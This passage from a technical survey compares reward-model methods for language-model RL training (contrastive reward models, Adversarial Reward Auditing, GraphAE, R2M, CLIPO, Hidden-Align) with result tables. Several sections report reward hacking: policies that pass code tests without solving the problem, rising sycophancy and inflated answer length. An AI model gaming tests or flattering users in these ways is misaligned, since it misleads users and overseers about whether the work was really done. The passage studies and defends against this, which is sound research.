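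Selection among samples is easier to compare with PPO because both are measured by accuracy. When each reward model picked the best of 50 solutions, the contrastive model's choice was correct 7.9 percentage points more often on MATH and 3.8 points more often on GSM8K. After PPO, the gaps were 1.7 points on MATH and 1.2 points on GSM8K, about a fifth and a third of the gaps in selection.

Nath and colleagues suggest that the training data limited the gain, because the reward models learned from Mixtral's solutions instead of the policy's own. They propose collecting new pairs from the policy, retraining the reward model on them and repeating the process. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC and selection tests also used solutions from Code Llama, so the reward models faced the same mismatch there. The mismatch would hurt PPO more only as training moves the policy away from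 its starting point.

PPO also discards the reward model's ability to recognise hard problems, which is part of what AUROC measures. The value model learns to predict low scores on these problems, and subtracting its prediction removes that part of the reward. The training was also short and limited by a low learning rate and a KL penalty, whereas picking the best of 50 solutions has no such limits.

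### Exploiting the link between reward and similarity

With a linear reward head, unfinished solutions can get high rewards, so a policy might learn to stop early. To test for such reward hacking, Nath and colleagues extended PPO to five episodes, or passes over the problems, with one run for each reward model. The table shows the unweighted average accuracy over the seven test sets:

| Episode | Ordinary reward model | Contrastive reward model |
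|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 74.2% |

Accuracy rose and then levelled off with both reward models, but stayed 1.2 to 1.6 points higher with the contrastive one. Nath and colleagues concluded from the rewards and response lengths that training was fairly stable and the policy did not exploit the reward. They think the low learning rate helped by keeping the policy from changing much.

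The run rules out severe exploitation under these settings, because a solution without a final answer counts as wrong, so a policy that had learned to stop early would have lost accuracy. But the ordinary reward model, which is much worse at ranking MATH solutions, was not exploited either. The test may have put too little pressure on both models to reveal a weakness. Training lasted five episodes, or about 490 rounds of 512 responses, and both the KL penalty and some continued training on complete, correct solutions limited how far the policy moved.

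How long a test must run to reveal a flaw in the reward depends on the flaw. Beigi and colleagues tracked reward and true performance during training on three kinds of task. In programming, the policy soon learned to pass tests without solving the problem, and true performance collapsed while the reward rose sharply. When the reward model favoured long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user instead of keeping to a correct answer, took much longer to appear. Reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

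Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because incomplete solutions are easy to spot. A harder test would train a policy on open-ended writing for much longer, with a weaker KL penalty, and have people judge whether the responses are complete.

### Lowering the reward of suspect responses

Beigi and colleagues developed a defence called Adversarial Reward Auditing. Their auditor is a classifier with 25 to 50 million parameters that takes a frozen reward model's hidden state for a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine. During PPO, the policy receives this reward instead of the ordinary score $R$:

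$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ at 2, a response with an $A$ of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with an $A$ of 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive scores, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it almost to zero. The pairwise loss doesn't fix where zero lies, so developers have to shift the scores above zero first.

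The auditor learns from two classes of examples. Genuine examples are preferred responses that also pass a task-specific check. The others come from a partner model trained to expose weaknesses in the reward model. Training combines an ordinary classification loss with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together examples of the same class.

The main results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code solved on held-out tests |
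|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

With the auditor, sycophancy fell almost to its level before reinforcement learning, while helpfulness stayed within a point of plain PPO. The KL penalty also reduced sycophancy, but it lowered helpfulness by nine points because it restrains good and bad changes alike. The retrained reward model was trained on the same partner's responses as the auditor, so better examples don't explain the difference between those two rows.

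The auditor works because the hidden states contain information that the score leaves out. In a test with 500 genuine and 500 exploitative high-reward responses, the average reward was 0.91 for the genuine ones and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

#### What the contrastive term adds

Beigi and colleagues retrained the auditor on the same examples with different losses. AUC in the table (the same measure as AUROC) shows how well the auditor tells exploitative responses from genuine ones.

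| Auditor's training loss | Detection AUC | Sycophancy | Response length | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.76 | 40.6% | 181 | 26.2% |
| Contrastive only | 0.73 | 44.2% | 204 | 34.8% |
| Both, contrastive weight 0.1 | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| Both, contrastive weight 0.5 | 0.75 | 42.5% | 205 | 33.8% |

The contrastive term helps at a moderate weight, but most of the benefit comes from having an auditor at all. Classification alone accounts for 27.0 of the 31.2 points by which sycophancy fell, and for 30.7 of the 38.5 points on cheating. Contrastive training alone does worse because it separates the classes without teaching the auditor accurate probabilities, which the reward formula depends on. A contrastive weight of 0.5 probably hurts for the same reason. Weights from 0.05 to 0.2 all gave an AUC of at least 0.80, so the weight doesn't need to be exact.

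The choice of negatives mattered about as much as the contrastive term. Many of the partner's high-scoring responses are good, so treating them all as exploitative adds wrong labels. Beigi and colleagues kept as negatives only those that scored well above the preferred response and whose hidden states did not lie in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. Without this filter, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

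An auditor's performance also depends on which exploits it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The method can also miss flaws that come from the preference data, because the reward model may not distinguish a response that exploits them from a genuinely preferred one.

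### Advantages from the reward model's hidden states

Many recent methods replace PPO's value model with a comparison inside a group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the advantage of each is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, correct the rewards in this formula for noise. Their method, GraphAE, takes the reward model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of each response. It then replaces the rewards $r$ with values $x$ that minimise

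$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The first sum keeps the new values near the original rewards. The second pulls together the values of responses with similar hidden states. $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. If the first two have a $K$ of 0.8, the third is far from both, and λ is 0.5, the new values are 2.56, 1.44 and 0.

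The GraphAE experiments used an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model and eight responses per prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, GraphAE raised GRPO's win rate from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and from 35.9% to 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers. With a correction for answer length, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 36.3% to 42.9%, so longer answers may explain a small part of the gain. Gains for Llama 3 8B were smaller, at 2.7 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

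As a control, Li and colleagues pulled all rewards in a group towards their mean by the same proportion. Under the GRPO formula, this should change nothing, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation shrink together. The control is therefore of little use for judging smoothing, but it gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. Its length-corrected win rates ranged from 34.5% to 36.4%, a spread much smaller than GraphAE's gain of 6.6 points.

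Another experiment changed the source of the similarities. Using the policy's hidden states gave a moderate gain, while assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses made the results worse than plain GRPO. Similarities based only on the rewards gave almost no gain. Hidden states trained with the contrastive method of Nath and colleagues might therefore add little to GraphAE, because that method's similarity score nearly duplicates the reward when the reward head is linear. Alternatively, contrastive training might give each response more suitable neighbours. Running GraphAE with both of Nath and colleagues' reward models would settle this.

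### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, a problem Nath and colleagues hoped to solve by retraining on new pairs. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, a solution that requires less computation. An added attention layer lets the reward model use the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response, and the influence of these states grows during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this layer and the reward head.

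R2M was tested with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses. R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length. On a summarisation task, the gain was 6.3 points.

The retraining uses no new human labels. In each group, the response with the highest reward becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. This keeps the reward model confident about the policy's current responses, but it can't correct the model's errors. A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model may get the highest reward, and R2M would then reinforce the mistake. MetaRM, from the paper by Wang and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It trains the reward model to spread out its scores for the policy's new responses, without information about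 which ones are better.

### CLIPO: rewarding agreement among correct solutions

When a program can check the final answer, training doesn't need a reward model, but a contrastive loss can still add to the reward. A plain check gives the same reward to a sound solution and to one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPO*, assume that sound solutions to a problem have much in common while errors vary, so they give a higher reward to correct solutions that resemble each other:

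1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. For each solution, CLIPO averages the policy's last-layer hidden states over all tokens.
3. A small linear layer, the contrastive head, converts each average into a shorter vector.
4. For each correct solution, CLIPO computes an InfoNCE loss with another correct solution as the positive and the rest of the group as negatives.
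5. It multiplies this loss by 0.2 and subtracts the result from the solution's reward of 1, up to a maximum of 0.5.

A correct solution with a loss of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.9, and one with a loss of 2 gets 0.6. An incorrect solution gets 0, so a correct solution always scores higher. The drawback is that CLIPO penalises valid but unusual proofs, because they look much like outliers caused by faulty reasoning. It also would not penalise a mistake that most of the solutions share.

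Cui and colleagues added CLIPO to GRPO and three related algorithms. For Qwen2.5 3B, trained on GSM8K, this raised average accuracy on eight tests by 0.1 to 1.1 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, trained on MATH and tested on six harder sets, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points. The largest gain with GRPO, 3.4 points, was on a modified version of GSM8K with more complex problems, while accuracy on GSM8K itself rose by only 0.2 points. This difference fits CLIPO's aim of rewarding sound reasoning over memorised answers.

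When Cui and colleagues froze the contrastive head instead of training it, about 70% of GRPO's gain disappeared in both experiments. At a temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.02, average accuracy on the harder tests was 42.1%, below GRPO's 42.3% without CLIPO.

One comparison suggests that differences of half a point are mostly noise. With GSM8K training, the InfoNCE version gained 1.1 points and the supervised contrastive version gained 0.6, even though the two provide the same signal on average, apart from the cap on the penalty. The InfoNCE version picks its positive at random from the other correct solutions, and averaging its loss over all possible picks gives exactly the supervised contrastive loss.

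### Hidden-Align: pulling correct solutions together

*Right Makes Might* uses Hidden-Align, a loss without negatives that pulls together the policy's last-layer hidden states from just before the final answer in correct solutions. It changes the hidden states directly and needs no contrastive head, whereas CLIPO turns similarity into a reward, which makes some solutions more likely.

The paper combined this loss with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and reports average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

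| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.8% | 37.4% | 41.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.8% | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 |

These gains are several times as large as CLIPO's, although the models, training data and tests differ. On one AIME problem, the 4B model answered correctly in 11 of 32 attempts after ordinary training and gave the same wrong answer in eight. With Hidden-Align, it answered correctly in 26 attempts and had no dominant wrong answer.

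The choice of representation matters a lot. Applying the loss to the last layer gave the 49.7% average on four competition sets, while applying it to one of four earlier layers gave only 43.2% to 44.2%. Aligning the scores for possible next tokens, which the model computes directly from the last hidden state, gave 42.6%, close to the 41.7% without the loss. The benefit therefore doesn't come simply from making the model's next-token predictions more alike.

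Accuracy peaked after 160 to 200 training steps and then fell, both with and without Hidden-Align. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, so its results show each method's peak accuracy rather than its final accuracy. It also says the method adds no training overhead, although it requires an additional pass through the solutions to collect their hidden states.
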